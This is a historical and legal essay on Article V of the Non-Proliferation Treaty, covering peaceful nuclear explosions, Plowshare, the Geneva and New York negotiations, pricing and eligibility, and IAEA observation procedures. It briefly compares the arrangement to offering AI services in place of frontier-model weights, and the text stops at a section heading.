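# Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the promise of peaceful nuclear explosions, and AI services in place of frontier AI

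## What was a peaceful nuclear explosion, and why did states want one?

Article V of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT) deals with the civil use of nuclear explosions. Hopes for the technology were high in the 1960s, when American planners expected it to dig harbours and free natural gas from rock. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Almost all the countries that joined it gave up nuclear explosives of every kind, and in return Article V promised them a share of any benefits the explosions might bring to engineering and mining. The states that already had the bomb would supply the explosions so that no other state would need to build the device, but no country ever received an explosion under Article V.

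### The exchange

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of its wealth or technical ability.

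Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to open all their civil nuclear activity to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to explosives.

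The negotiators knew this arrangement was lopsided. In his 1980 account, *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Goldschmidt, then chairman of the IAEA's Board of Governors, points out that Article I required no sacrifice from the nuclear powers, since they had hardly ever wanted to give their weapons away. The non-nuclear states therefore looked to three other articles for something in return. Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits states that can help to do so. Article V promises the benefits of peaceful explosions. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

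Countries valued these differently. West Germany, Japan and Italy cared most about Article IV, because they feared a handicap in the commercial nuclear business. The poorest countries wanted disarmament and technical help. Goldschmidt judged that they got little on disarmament, since a promise to keep negotiating does not bind anyone to a result. Article V was the narrowest of the three and the only one that gave back part of what Article II had taken away.

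### Digging with a bomb

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear explosion for a civil purpose. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a member of Egypt's delegation to the negotiations, traces the idea to the early American tests in the Pacific. In 1949 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, greatly exaggerated when he told the United Nations that his country was already irrigating deserts and cutting through jungle with such explosions.

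The United States pursued the idea more systematically. According to Pell's *“Peaceful” nuclear explosions?* (2023), the Suez crisis of 1956 led Harold Brown, a physicist at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, to consider whether nuclear explosives could cut a new sea-level canal. Scientists from three weapons laboratories met in secret in February 1957 to discuss the possibilities, and in June 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced a programme called Plowshare, after the biblical verse about beating swords into ploughshares. Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted it hardest, told Alaskans to "just drop us a card" if their mountain was in the wrong place.

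The effect of an underground explosion depends mostly on its depth. In a cratering explosion, the device is close enough to the surface that the blast throws earth and radioactive debris up and outwards, leaving a crater. In a contained explosion, the device is deep enough that the rock above contains the blast. The explosion hollows out a cavity, whose roof then usually collapses, leaving a tall chimney of rubble with cracks running into the surrounding rock.

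The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosives* (1959), a summary for the American military, says that fully containing an explosion requires a depth of about 450 feet multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons, a kiloton being the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. For a one-kiloton device, that is 450 feet (137 metres). At 280 feet (85 metres) in Nevada desert soil, about fifty metres shallower, the agency expected the same device to leave a crater the size of a small quarry, 126 feet deep with a volume of about 320,000 cubic yards. The rule underestimated the risk of venting: Plowshare's first nuclear shot, a three-kiloton device in 1961, should have needed about 200 metres of cover, but it was buried at 361 metres and still vented through its shaft.

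The distinction soon mattered legally, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, and bans underground ones too if they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Contained explosions could meet that condition, but in Shaker's view the cratering explosions needed for canals and harbours mostly could not.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, sorts the planned uses the same way. The cratering uses were canals, harbours, dams, open-pit mines, and cuts through mountains for roads and railways. Planners worked out some of these in detail on paper. Project Chariot, the Alaskan harbour, at first called for four 100-kiloton devices and two of one megaton (1,000 kilotons). By 1959 the planners had cut this to three of 20 kilotons and two of 200 to reduce the cost. The explosions would have dug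 an entrance channel 600 yards long and a basin behind it, on a coast that, according to weather studies, would be free of ice for about four months a year. Planners also studied a sea-level canal across Panama, with a cut of about 50 miles through ground up to 1,100 feet high.

Industry took more interest in contained explosions. Some natural gas is held in rock too tight to let it flow to a well, and a nuclear blast would crack that rock over a much wider radius than ordinary methods could. A blast might also open up oil shale, or break an ore body so that miners could dissolve the metal out in place. The rubble chimney it left could be used for storage. Project Ketch, a 1960s proposal, would have set off a 24-kiloton explosion about a kilometre beneath a Pennsylvania state forest to make room for 13 million cubic metres of gas.

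States without the bomb had projects of their own. Egypt considered channeling Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a basin in its Western Desert, to generate electricity as it fell. Brazil's delegates at the treaty talks talked about building canals, connecting river systems and recovering oil and gas.

### Why it looked cheap

*Plowshare Program Peaceful Uses for Nuclear Explosives*, a report on the work at Livermore, calls thermonuclear explosives a "potentially cheap and almost inexhaustible energy source". One reason for such claims was the small size of nuclear devices. By Shaker's figures, a 25-kiloton device fits down a borehole less than a metre wide, whereas using TNT to release the same energy would require digging a spherical cavity 30 metres across.

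The other is price. A nuclear device needs a certain amount of costly material and careful assembly whatever its yield, and the hydrogen bomb made additional yield cheap. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission projected a charge of $600,000 for a two-megaton device, or 30 cents per ton of explosive power. The equivalent TNT would have cost about $200 million, or $100 per ton. Cratering benefited from cheap yield because the volume of earth a device moves rises almost in proportion to its yield. By the scaling rules of the time, ten times the yield moved about eight times the earth. These figures help explain why early theoretical studies, as the Defense Atomic Support Agency reported, found savings "by factors up to several hundred".

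But the explosive is only part of the cost of a harbour. The 1964 charges covered making, arming and firing the device, but not safety studies, site preparation, transport or burying the device. The agency estimated that Project Chariot would cost about $7 million without the devices. Its five devices would have added at most $3 million, even at the $600,000 charged for a device ten times as powerful as the largest one planned. Chariot was an experiment that required many surveys, so the other costs of a routine job might have been lower. Even so, the famous ratio applied only to the smaller part of the bill, and it left out the cost of evacuations, delays and unsaleable gas caused by radioactivity.

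### One device, two purposes

The smallest charges in the Chariot plan, at 20 kilotons, had about the yield of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so a state that has learned to build one has learned to build a nuclear weapon. This overlap shaped the history of Article V.

Warheads did not necessarily make good digging tools, because engineers wanted devices that left little radioactive debris. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* (PNE stands for peaceful nuclear explosive) concludes that most civil uses needed special designs. But even these designs would still work as weapons. The United States had run into this problem at home before it argued the point abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the designs for peaceful and military devices were so similar that the Atomic Energy Commission could not declassify them, and therefore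 began Plowshare as a secret programme.

In August 1966 the American delegation argued at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the treaty was being negotiated, that no state could learn to set off peaceful nuclear explosions without also learning to set off nuclear weapons, so a treaty that banned only weapons would leave a gap. The Soviet Union agreed by the end of that year, which is why Articles I and II include the words "other nuclear explosive devices". American law since 1954 had defined an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, and a treaty built on that definition would have let any government make a bomb by declaring that it was for excavation.

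Brazil, supported by India, was the most outspoken opponent of the ban. Its delegates compared the ban to asking peaceful countries to stop making dynamite. They also said that a ban on explosions would not stop a determined government, since a state could build a weapon without testing one, and that a state with a civil device would still have several steps to take before it had a usable arsenal. These last two points are fair, and they are good reasons to want inspections as well as a ban, but they don't show that a civil device would be harmless. The great majority of states took the American side. Japan and Italy accepted the ban on the condition that it would no longer apply if someone found a way to make a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon. The American delegation had already conceded this principle. Shaker doubted that anyone would ever invent such an explosive, and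 nobody has.

So the states that signed gave up civil nuclear explosions as well as weapons. Earlier nuclear supply contracts had barred military use but not civil explosions. As Goldschmidt notes, this was the first time a treaty had barred most of the world from a peaceful use of nuclear fission. The United States and the Soviet Union were then spending heavily on civil explosions, and publicity for them was at its height. Nobody yet knew whether the technology would be profitable. A government about to sign away the right to try it might lose nothing, or it might give the nuclear powers a lasting industrial advantage.

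Goldschmidt recalls that many non-nuclear states felt the loss deeply, and concludes that this compelled the two superpowers to offer them a share of the benefits. Shaker reports that these states saw the promise as compensation for renouncing the device. Most were content with it, but Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make the explosives themselves, which no offer of a service could give them.

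Article V is of interest again because some proposals about artificial intelligence have the same outline. Countries that agreed not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would get to use it. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Handing over the weights would be the nearest equivalent to handing over the bomb. The proposals therefore rely on AI services, in which the recipient uses a model that stays on the supplier's computers or under the supplier's control, much as a country under Article V would have received a harbour without ever holding the device. However, a supplier can withhold only what it alone controls, and anyone can download the weights of open-weight models without promising anything in return.

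## What exactly did Article V promise?

Article V obliges every party to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions reach the states that gave up the device. It also calls for a low price, international observers, and a further agreement to settle the details. Diplomats argued over the wording for almost two years. The promise began as an American statement of intent, became a paragraph in the preamble, and ended up as a duty in the body of the treaty, mostly because Mexico kept pressing for one. The text required suppliers to share the technology if it ever worked, but not to develop it to that point.

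### The American offer

Adrian Fisher of the American delegation raised the subject on 9 August 1966 at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) in Geneva. He argued that a civil device is also a weapon, and he made an economic case, according to the ENDC's *Final verbatim record of the Conference of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament*. He said the projects of greatest interest, such as canals and dams, needed highly sophisticated thermonuclear devices, the family that includes the hydrogen bomb. Simpler fission devices released too much radioactivity and used material that was too costly. After years of study, the United States still had to solve several difficult technical problems before it could demonstrate an application that was sound and worth the money. The difficulties would be "infinitely greater" for a newcomer, and a state that went ahead regardless could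 hardly expect the world to believe that its purposes were only peaceful.

This helped the case for banning civil devices. It also meant that nobody knew how large the offered benefits would be, since by Fisher's own account no one yet had a working application to share.

The offer became more definite the following spring. In February 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told the committee in a message that the United States was prepared to provide explosion services to other countries without discrimination. On 14 March the Soviet delegate, Roschin, said that the procedures and conditions for such explosions were a separate question, which needed a separate agreement. A week later, on 21 March, William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, agreed with him and set out five principles for that agreement. The idea, in Foster's words, was to "share these benefits without sharing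 the explosive devices themselves". The ENDC record of the meeting gives the principles in full. In short:

1. If peaceful explosions proved technically and economically feasible, and if the Limited Test Ban Treaty permitted them, the nuclear-weapon states should offer an explosion service. The supplier state would keep the device in its custody and fire it under international observation.
2. Other states should be able to request the service through an international body in which they took part. The body might consider whether a project was feasible and safe, and which requests should come first.
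3. The supplier states would keep the cost as low as possible and would not, for example, charge for research and development.
4. The parties to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, nuclear and non-nuclear, would consult fully about any amendment that a feasible project required.
5. The nuclear powers would work out the conditions and procedures in full consultation with everyone else.

Foster said the second principle was meant to answer a worry that Egypt's delegate, Khallaf, had raised at the previous meeting. Under it, once the nuclear powers were ready to use such explosions in practice, they would not withhold them from others because of "extraneous considerations", meaning politics. Foster suggested the IAEA as the body, and was willing to consider others if that proved impractical.

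The first principle set two conditions, and both mattered later. The technology had to work, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty had to allow it. Cratering explosions mostly failed the second condition. So for a country that wanted a harbour or a canal, the fourth principle mattered as much as the first, but it is the only one of the five not reflected in Article V.

### Mexico asks for a duty

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty, which mentioned peaceful explosions only in the preamble. According to the United Nations yearbook for that year, the parties would affirm the principle that the potential benefits of nuclear technology, including explosive devices, should be available to non-nuclear-weapon states without discrimination. A preamble states a treaty's purpose and can guide the interpretation of its articles, but it does not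 itself create obligations. Only a minority of the committee thought a mention in the preamble was enough.

Mexico drafted an article, and its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented the text on 19 September 1967. The ENDC's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) gives his reasoning, which is the clearest statement anyone made of what Article V was meant to do. He accepted the American point that civil devices were "nothing other than nuclear bombs", and so accepted that non-nuclear states must give them up. But he argued that such explosions might one day have enormous economic potential, for instance in vast engineering projects, and that a state gave up the right to carry them out on the understanding that it would still enjoy the benefits. Because of this "indissoluble link", he said, the right to the benefits belonged in the same treaty as the renunciation,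 at least in its essentials, even if a later agreement had to settle the details.

The State Department had the text of the Mexican draft a day early. *The Mexican Amendments*, a telegram from the American mission in Geneva, reproduces it. Under the draft, nuclear-weapon states party to the treaty "shall provide adequate means and facilities" to make the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to the non-nuclear parties. Non-nuclear states would request help through an international body on which they had adequate representation, under procedures set by a special agreement. Suppliers would have to help without discrimination and could not refuse because of extraneous considerations. The charge for devices should be as low as possible and exclude research and development.

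Castañeda took almost all of this from the superpowers' own words. Most came from their preamble, and the phrase about extraneous considerations came from Foster's speech in March. But he turned a statement of intent into an obligation and named the states that owed it. He also made the international body the only channel, because non-nuclear states were reluctant to be "subject to the good will of the nuclear Powers".

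Britain objected three weeks later. As a nuclear-weapon state, it fell under Mexico's first sentence, but it had no extensive programme of peaceful explosions and no plans for one. The British delegate said the country's geography and population density made it doubtful that anyone would ever want to set off such explosions there. Under Mexico's wording, he said, a nuclear-weapon state might have to develop a whole technology for others' benefit, even if it had neither the wish nor the resources to do so.

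That was a reasonable complaint, since a text drafted with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind would have bound Britain to supply something it did not have. The drafts of 18 January 1968, the first to contain an Article V, no longer placed the duty on the nuclear-weapon states. Instead, "Each Party" undertook to co-operate so that the benefits would become available. The drafters could have dealt with the complaint more narrowly, for example by limiting the duty to states that already carried out peaceful explosions. According to the ENDC record, Britain's delegate called the new draft an improvement and said his country would contribute if it ever developed the technology.

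Mexico's article had therefore become part of the treaty, but in a weaker form. The duty fell equally on every party, including those with no nuclear industry, so no particular state could be blamed for failing to perform it. The promise not to withhold help for extraneous reasons was gone, as was the reference to "adequate means and facilities". The drafts also added a second channel, bilateral agreements between a supplier and a recipient, which Mexico had deliberately left out.

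### What changed in New York

The United Nations General Assembly then debated the treaty in the spring of 1968. Several governments complained that a duty to co-operate was too weak. India's delegate, whose government had larger objections to the treaty, said there was no positive legal obligation to provide anything. On 16 May Mexico proposed new changes it had worked out with other Latin American countries, particularly Colombia and Chile.

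The superpowers accepted a good part of them. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) describes to the Mexican foreign ministry the effort to gather Latin American support for the treaty, and its limits. The Argentine and Brazilian delegates told García Robles that they saw the treaty's value but would not back it while it prohibited peaceful explosions. Mexico and Brazil had already disagreed for some time about whether the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone permitted such explosions. Their delegates argued about this at a November 1967 meeting of the committee's non-aligned members, recorded in the Wilson Center's *25th Meeting of Non-Aligned Group with Discussion on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1967).

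The most important change replaced a duty to co-operate with a duty to take measures. Mexico suggested that each party should undertake "to adopt the pertinent measures to ensure" the benefits, and the final text commits each party to take appropriate measures to ensure them. A state could co-operate merely by attending meetings, but the new wording requires it to act, and others can ask whether its measures were suited to ensuring the benefits. The American delegate told the Assembly's First Committee on 31 May that the new wording bound the parties explicitly and emphatically.

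Mexico won three further additions. The benefits would be made available "in accordance with this Treaty", the explosions would take place under international observation, and negotiations on the special agreement would begin as soon as possible after the treaty came into force. The duty still fell on each party, however, and bilateral agreements remained an option.

### Reading the clause

The word "appropriate" limits the opening phrase. The treaty does not define which measures are appropriate, and no court or committee had the job of deciding. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which would have had to supply the American explosions, told Congress in 1970 that Article V did not spell out the appropriate measures. It also said that the article set no specific obligations to develop any particular application and did not specify any "level of effort or time scale" for doing so.

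The commission had an interest in a narrow reading, but the text supports that reading because it refers to "potential benefits," which may never exist. The drafters could hardly have written anything firmer in 1968, when both superpowers were still exploring what the technology could do. No prudent government would have promised a canal when the method had not yet produced one. As a result, a supplier could comply fully with Article V and deliver nothing if peaceful nuclear explosions never proved beneficial.

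Sceptics at the time went further, pointing out that "potential benefits" could mean new findings about earthquakes, soil or weather, all of which a supplier could hand over without setting off a single explosion in a recipient's territory. The vague wording also helped recipients, since it covered training and scientific exchange as well as finished harbours. In 1967 Nigeria had asked for its scientists, and those of other non-nuclear states, to work alongside the scientists developing the devices. The United States declined but said it was ready to share what it knew about applications.

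The phrase "any peaceful applications" covers gas, canals, mining and any other use, because the drafters did not know which would succeed. But it did not oblige the suppliers to develop any particular one. Egypt could not point to the Qattara Depression and demand work on canals, and if the suppliers chose to put all their effort into natural gas, they would have only gas applications to share.

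The US Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department also held that the negotiating record limited Article V to applications already developed, and that the nuclear-weapon states had no obligation to carry out experiments abroad. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that once the commission had found particular applications feasible, it planned to offer a commercial service. It would make the device, carry it to the site, place it in the hole, arm it and fire it, and review the plans for safety. The user would pay the set rates and take care of matters on the ground.

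The distinction caused an awkward exchange in February 1969, when the commission was considering a nuclear excavation for a harbour in the north of Western Australia. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, asked whether it was not "a little odd" to choose a country that had not signed the treaty. Seaborg answered that the project was research for the commission's own programme and replaced an experiment it would otherwise have carried out elsewhere. Under his reading, signatories had no claim to an experiment because the treaty promised only finished applications, while a non-signatory could have one if it suited the supplier. Yet experiments were the only explosions anyone could offer in 1969, and no finished application could be developed without them.

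Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, including Representative Hosmer, worried that the Plowshare programme was moving too slowly for the United States to meet its treaty obligations. Their concern makes sense only if the treaty implied some duty to keep working on the technology. Officials assured them that work would continue but did not concede that the text required it. The Atomic Energy Commission also had legal authority only for research and demonstrations, not for a commercial explosion service, so it could not yet sell what the United States had promised abroad.

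The words "in accordance with this Treaty" made clear that a recipient could not use Article V to demand the device itself or the details of its design. Articles I and II already forbade both.

After price, recipients cared most about the commitment to non-discrimination. The superpowers readily promised that devices would not be scarce, that foreign users would pay no more than domestic ones, that suppliers would not use the service for political pressure, and that a recipient who feared unfair treatment could choose between the international body and a bilateral deal. South Africa, which had reason for concern, told the General Assembly in May 1968 that other international bodies had already denied some members, on political and other grounds, rights that they believed were theirs.

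Very little of this reassurance is in the text. Article V requires that the benefits go to the non-nuclear parties "on a non-discriminatory basis", which on its ordinary meaning concerns how one recipient is treated compared with another. A supplier that refused everyone would therefore have complied with that requirement. Mexico's deleted phrase would have done more, because it prohibited refusing for the wrong reasons even if the refusal was general. Mexico raised the idea again in a paper for a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in August 1968, proposing that services should meet the recipient's real needs, as judged by its own government, without political considerations.

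International observation had been in Foster's first principle, but it was missing from every later draft until Mexico put it back. It protected both sides, because observers could confirm that the supplier had kept control of the device and that nobody was using a civil project as cover for a military test. The clause left open who would observe and what they could look at, and it did not cover explosions that a nuclear-weapon state set off at home. In February 1968 Sweden proposed amendments that pointed towards international licensing of all peaceful explosions, including these domestic ones. The two superpowers rejected them, saying such matters could wait until there was a treaty ending all nuclear tests. The Swedish delegate reminded them that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be very hard to amend later, since any nuclear-weapon state could block a change.

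Under Article V, non-nuclear parties "shall be able to obtain" the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions through a special agreement or agreements and an appropriate international body on which they have adequate representation. No such agreement existed yet, so what reads like a right depended on future negotiations. The parties had to start negotiating "as soon as possible" after the treaty came into force, but they had no deadline for finishing. Mexico's proposal in May 1968 called for getting the General Assembly's approval of the agreement quickly, which would have required a finished text. Mexico obtained only a commitment to open the talks quickly.

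The final sentence allows non-nuclear parties to obtain the benefits through bilateral agreements instead. Foster told the Senate that this option did not have to wait for any multilateral agreement. That was an advantage for countries that did not want to wait, and Australia insisted on keeping the option. Sweden formally proposed deleting the sentence. Its delegates, with some others, feared that direct deals would offer cover for secret military co-operation and that suppliers would favour their friends. Another worry was that bilateral deals would make an international system less likely, because the countries with the best connections would already have what they wanted. The sentence does not oblige any supplier to conclude an agreement. It preserves an option that two willing governments would have had anyway, unless the treaty had removed it.

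### What the low price was worth

Under Article V the charge for the explosive devices must be "as low as possible" and exclude any charge for research and development. Tanzania's delegate reasonably found "as low as possible" vague, since the article doesn't say for whom or who would check. Ethiopia's delegate asked how far such a price could depart from what a monopolist would normally charge. Sweden pointed to Nobel-Paso Geonuclear, a company that an American gas firm and two European makers of explosives had set up in 1968 to sell consulting and services for nuclear explosions. Its existence suggested that someone expected a profit. The Soviet delegate replied that the clause made it impossible for any nuclear power to profit by manipulating prices, and the American delegate denied that monopoly pricing would apply. Neither pointed to a mechanism for enforcing the limit on price.

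The second half of the promise on price is more exact, because it rules out any charge for research and development. American officials explained that the United States could leave out these costs because it would have paid them with or without a treaty, and had already paid a large part of them to develop weapons. The concession therefore cost the suppliers little. It also covered only the development of the device, so users still had to pay for the studies, planning and design for a particular harbour or gas field.

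The 1964 list of the Atomic Energy Commission gives an idea of the sums.

| Yield | Charge | Per ton of TNT equivalent | Same energy in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | $350,000 | $35 | about $1 million |
| 2 megatons | $600,000 | $0.30 | about $200 million |

Between the two lines, the yield increases 200 times but the charge increases by only a little more than two thirds. The additional 1,990 kilotons cost $250,000, or about 13 cents per ton. Most of the price was therefore for the device itself, regardless of yield. For a small job, a nuclear device cost roughly a third as much as the same energy in TNT, and for a very large one it cost less than 1/300 as much. The savings were greatest for big excavations, the kind that the Limited Test Ban Treaty impeded.

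But making and firing the device was only a small part of the cost of a big project. Estimates from 1965 for a sea-level canal across Panama put explosives and firing services at roughly 15 per cent of the total.

Suppose a canal costs 100 units, 15 of them for explosives. If the supplier gave the explosives away, the canal would still cost 85. Halving the charge for them would save 7.5. Now suppose that without Article V the supplier would have added a research surcharge that doubled the price of the explosives. The canal would then have cost 115, and the treaty's promise would have saved the recipient 15 units, or about 13 per cent. The promise did not reduce the other 85 units. The saving would be useful, but it would rarely decide whether a government could afford the canal.

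The comparison is quite different for a state that was considering building its own device. One estimate from the period put the cost of explosives from the superpowers at as little as $350,000 per megaton, against about $50 million per megaton for a country that paid for all its own development. The Canadian and American delegates both reminded the non-nuclear states how much a national programme would cost them. The price clause therefore gave states a strong economic reason not to start such a programme, but a rather weak one to undertake nuclear excavation at all. A government that wanted a device for other reasons would not have been weighing its cost per megaton.

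Some governments recognised the remaining costs, and Malta and Mexico were the most active in proposing remedies in 1968. They suggested that the international programme, rather than the suppliers, should set the charge for the devices. Supplier states would pay for transport and for the engineering and safety work that the recipient could not manage itself, and a voluntary fund would help countries that could not finance a project. Together these proposals would have covered a good part of the remaining 85 units of cost, but none of them entered the treaty.

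### Who qualified

Article V promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions to the non-nuclear-weapon states party to the treaty. Governments still argued for the next several years about who should receive explosions, because the planned international service would be at the IAEA, whose members included states that had no intention of signing the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union held that the service was a way of carrying out Article V, so only parties to the NPT were entitled to it. Mexico and a large group of other countries wanted to include every state that had made a binding renunciation of nuclear weapons, whether through the NPT or another instrument. Mexico had in mind the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that created the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. It argued that Tlatelolco demanded more than the NPT because it aimed for the complete absence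 of nuclear weapons from the region. Some governments would have accepted a unilateral declaration as well. Brazil and India claimed the benefits for all members of the IAEA, because its Statute, they argued, already entitled them to help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Brazil had signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco and would have qualified under Mexico's rule, but it insisted on the wider one and on the right to make its own nuclear explosives.

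In December 1968 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on setting up the service. The two superpowers did not support the request, partly because it mentioned neither Article V nor the treaty. It passed in committee by 59 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. The United Nations' *Establishment, Within the Framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the resulting report of September 1969, described the three positions but did not bring them closer together. That December the Assembly voted on a new resolution, and Brazil and India were among the 37 countries that abstained. They objected that the resolution confused the international service with Article V.

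The superpowers were partly right about the treaty's text. Non-parties could not claim anything under Article V, since a treaty does not normally create rights for states that stay out of it. But Article V does not forbid a supplier to serve them, provided that the supplier keeps the device and meets the other conditions. The main disagreement was about incentives. If outsiders could have the same explosions on the same terms, the parties would get nothing special in return for what they had given up, and might reasonably question their membership. But refusing outsiders entirely would give a country such as Brazil one more reason to build its own device. Mexico's rule was the best answer to both concerns because it rewarded renunciation without requiring a particular treaty, and offered nothing to states that refused to renounce.

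The parties changed course in 1975, a year after India's explosion, at the first conference to review the treaty. They confirmed that Article V was for the benefit of the parties, but added that nuclear-weapon states could also provide explosion services to non-nuclear states outside the treaty, under the same kind of international observation and procedures. They insisted that access to the benefits must not lead to any spread of nuclear explosive capability. India rejected the declaration because it still left the nuclear-weapon states with a monopoly on the technology. In 1977 an advisory group at the IAEA recommended the same arrangements for all non-nuclear states, except that only the parties would get the preferential charge for explosives. By then the main practical advantage of having signed, as far as peaceful explosions were concerned, was a discount on the explosives, which the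 Panama estimates had put at about 15 per cent of a project's total cost.

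## How was a country supposed to obtain an explosion?

A government that wanted an explosion could apply to the IAEA, which would help it study the project, put it in touch with a supplier state and send observers to watch the device. Between 1969 and 1977 the agency worked out rules for the study and the observation, but it never settled the rules for the stage between them, when a supplier state would commit to a project and carry it out.

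### From inquiry to agreement

The outline comes from a report that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in June 1969 and the United Nations reprinted that September. The Board concluded that the agency had the technical competence and legal authority to serve as the international body described in Article V and to observe the explosions. The agency's Statute already let it act as an intermediary when one member supplied services to another. One delegation objected that the Board's conclusion was inconsistent with Article V, presumably because the article left the choice of body to an agreement that nobody had yet negotiated.

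The applicant would begin with a feasibility study, which it could do itself or with outside help. If the IAEA helped, it might pay for the work from United Nations development money or ask the applicant to pay some or all of the cost. The study would cover the blast's effects on the ground, the danger from shock and earth tremors, people's exposure to radiation, and whether the project made economic sense.

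In April 1974 a group of experts from supplier states and non-nuclear states turned this outline into a procedure. A request would pass through a preliminary review, pre-feasibility and feasibility studies, and a technical screening. The Board approved the procedure that September. By the end of the year the agency had also opened a register of supplier states, which offered explosions, and "consultant states", which offered surveys and studies. Consultant states did not need to have the bomb, and West Germany was among the first to show interest in this work.

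The Board modeled the safety review on its practice with nuclear reactors. The applicant government would choose experts from a list provided by the IAEA. Their findings would be advice to that government and would not commit the agency or the experts' own countries, so a bad review could not by itself stop a project. Sweden wanted an international body to license each explosion, but most governments preferred that the IAEA act as an intermediary. Australia told the agency that it should not intervene or arbitrate unless both sides asked it to.

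The applicant would then choose a supplier and sign an agreement with it and the IAEA on the terms of the service. The parties also had to conclude an observation agreement at least 60 days before the device, or any component of it, left the supplier's territory. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the International Observation by the Agency of Nuclear Explosions* (1973), which the Board had approved in June 1972, list what the observation agreement should contain. The two states would declare the purpose of the project, the number of devices, their approximate yields and the depth of each hole. They would also predict the effects on the ground, such as the size of the crater or chimney, which the observers could compare with the result.

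### Transport, firing and payment

International observation would begin when the device left the supplier's territory, or the ship or aircraft under the supplier's control, whichever came later. Observers would then keep watch 24 hours a day until the supplier fired the device or took it home. They could do this without always having the device in sight, by sealing a tamper-proof container, watching the outside of a building where the supplier's staff were working, and, once the device was in its hole, watching the ground above it. American officials also considered a guard force, mechanical or electronic protection, and fast transport to shorten the time that the device was exposed.

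After the supplier had fired the device, the observers would confirm that it had exploded, because someone could dig up an intact device and keep it. For a contained explosion, instruments that measured ground motion might be enough, and they would also show the approximate yield. The observers would then determine whether the explosion had served its declared purpose.

The debris of a nuclear explosion can give away a good deal about the device, so the supplier could name any radioactive materials it considered revealing, and the observers would check that nobody tried to collect them. The observers would have 90 days to send an interim report to the IAEA's Director General. When the observation was complete, the Director General would issue a record of it, the two states would have 30 days to add a report of their own, and the Board would inform all the agency's members.

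Under the guidelines, if something went wrong, the observers could do little more than report it at once to the Director General and the supplier's representative. If the states concerned did not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could, with the Board's approval, ask for the device to be withdrawn. If the observers failed to do their work through no fault of the two states, the explosion could go ahead without them. Emergencies such as a burning gas well had a faster route, but it needed the Board's specific approval.

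Payment was the least developed part of the system. Article V dealt only with the charge for the device. The IAEA still had not settled in 1977 who would pay for the studies and other help it arranged, and governments had no agreed way to obtain even an indicative price for an explosion. The IAEA's Board had warned in 1969 that a shortage of funds limited the agency's technical assistance.

### Proving custody without revealing the design

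The IAEA normally guards against the spread of weapons by accounting for nuclear material. It could not do that here, because the quantity of material inside an explosive device is design information. The observers could look only at the outside of the canister, and only the supplier's authorised nationals could access its interior or the documents describing it. This was enough for the observers to establish that the device had never left the supplier's custody, which was the first thing they had to show.

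It was harder to show that the purpose was civil. A supplier could dig a real harbour with a device that its weapons laboratory wanted to test, and observers who couldn't inspect the device would see only the harbour. According to Shaker, some people suggested declassifying part or all of the design of American civil devices, so that others could judge whether the devices served a military purpose. But that would have given non-nuclear states the information that the custody rules were meant to protect.

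A less risky option was for the supplier to describe the device's effects, such as how much earth it moved, how much rock it crushed, how much heat it produced and how large a cavity it made. A supplier that could specify these effects in advance had probably tested the device already, which made it less likely that the harbour was a disguised test. But instruments that measure the effects of a civil explosion can also collect data on the effects of weapons, so the observers would have had to limit the instruments to the minimum the project needed.

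The guidelines define the basic purpose of observation as verifying that nobody breaches Articles I and II, which prohibit the spread of nuclear explosives to states without them. An observer could therefore certify that Egypt, for example, had learned nothing about the bomb, but not that the supplier had learned nothing useful for its own weapons. In 1977 the IAEA's advisory group recommended keeping the guidelines under review, particularly on this point.

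For their domestic explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1976 that gave each access to the other's sites but provided for no international observers. But it barred both from taking part in an explosion in another country unless that country accepted the international observation foreseen in Article V. Observers under Article V were not responsible for radiation safety. The experts who prepared the guidelines left it to other parts of the IAEA, although it would have been the main concern for people living near a site.

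### The machinery in Vienna

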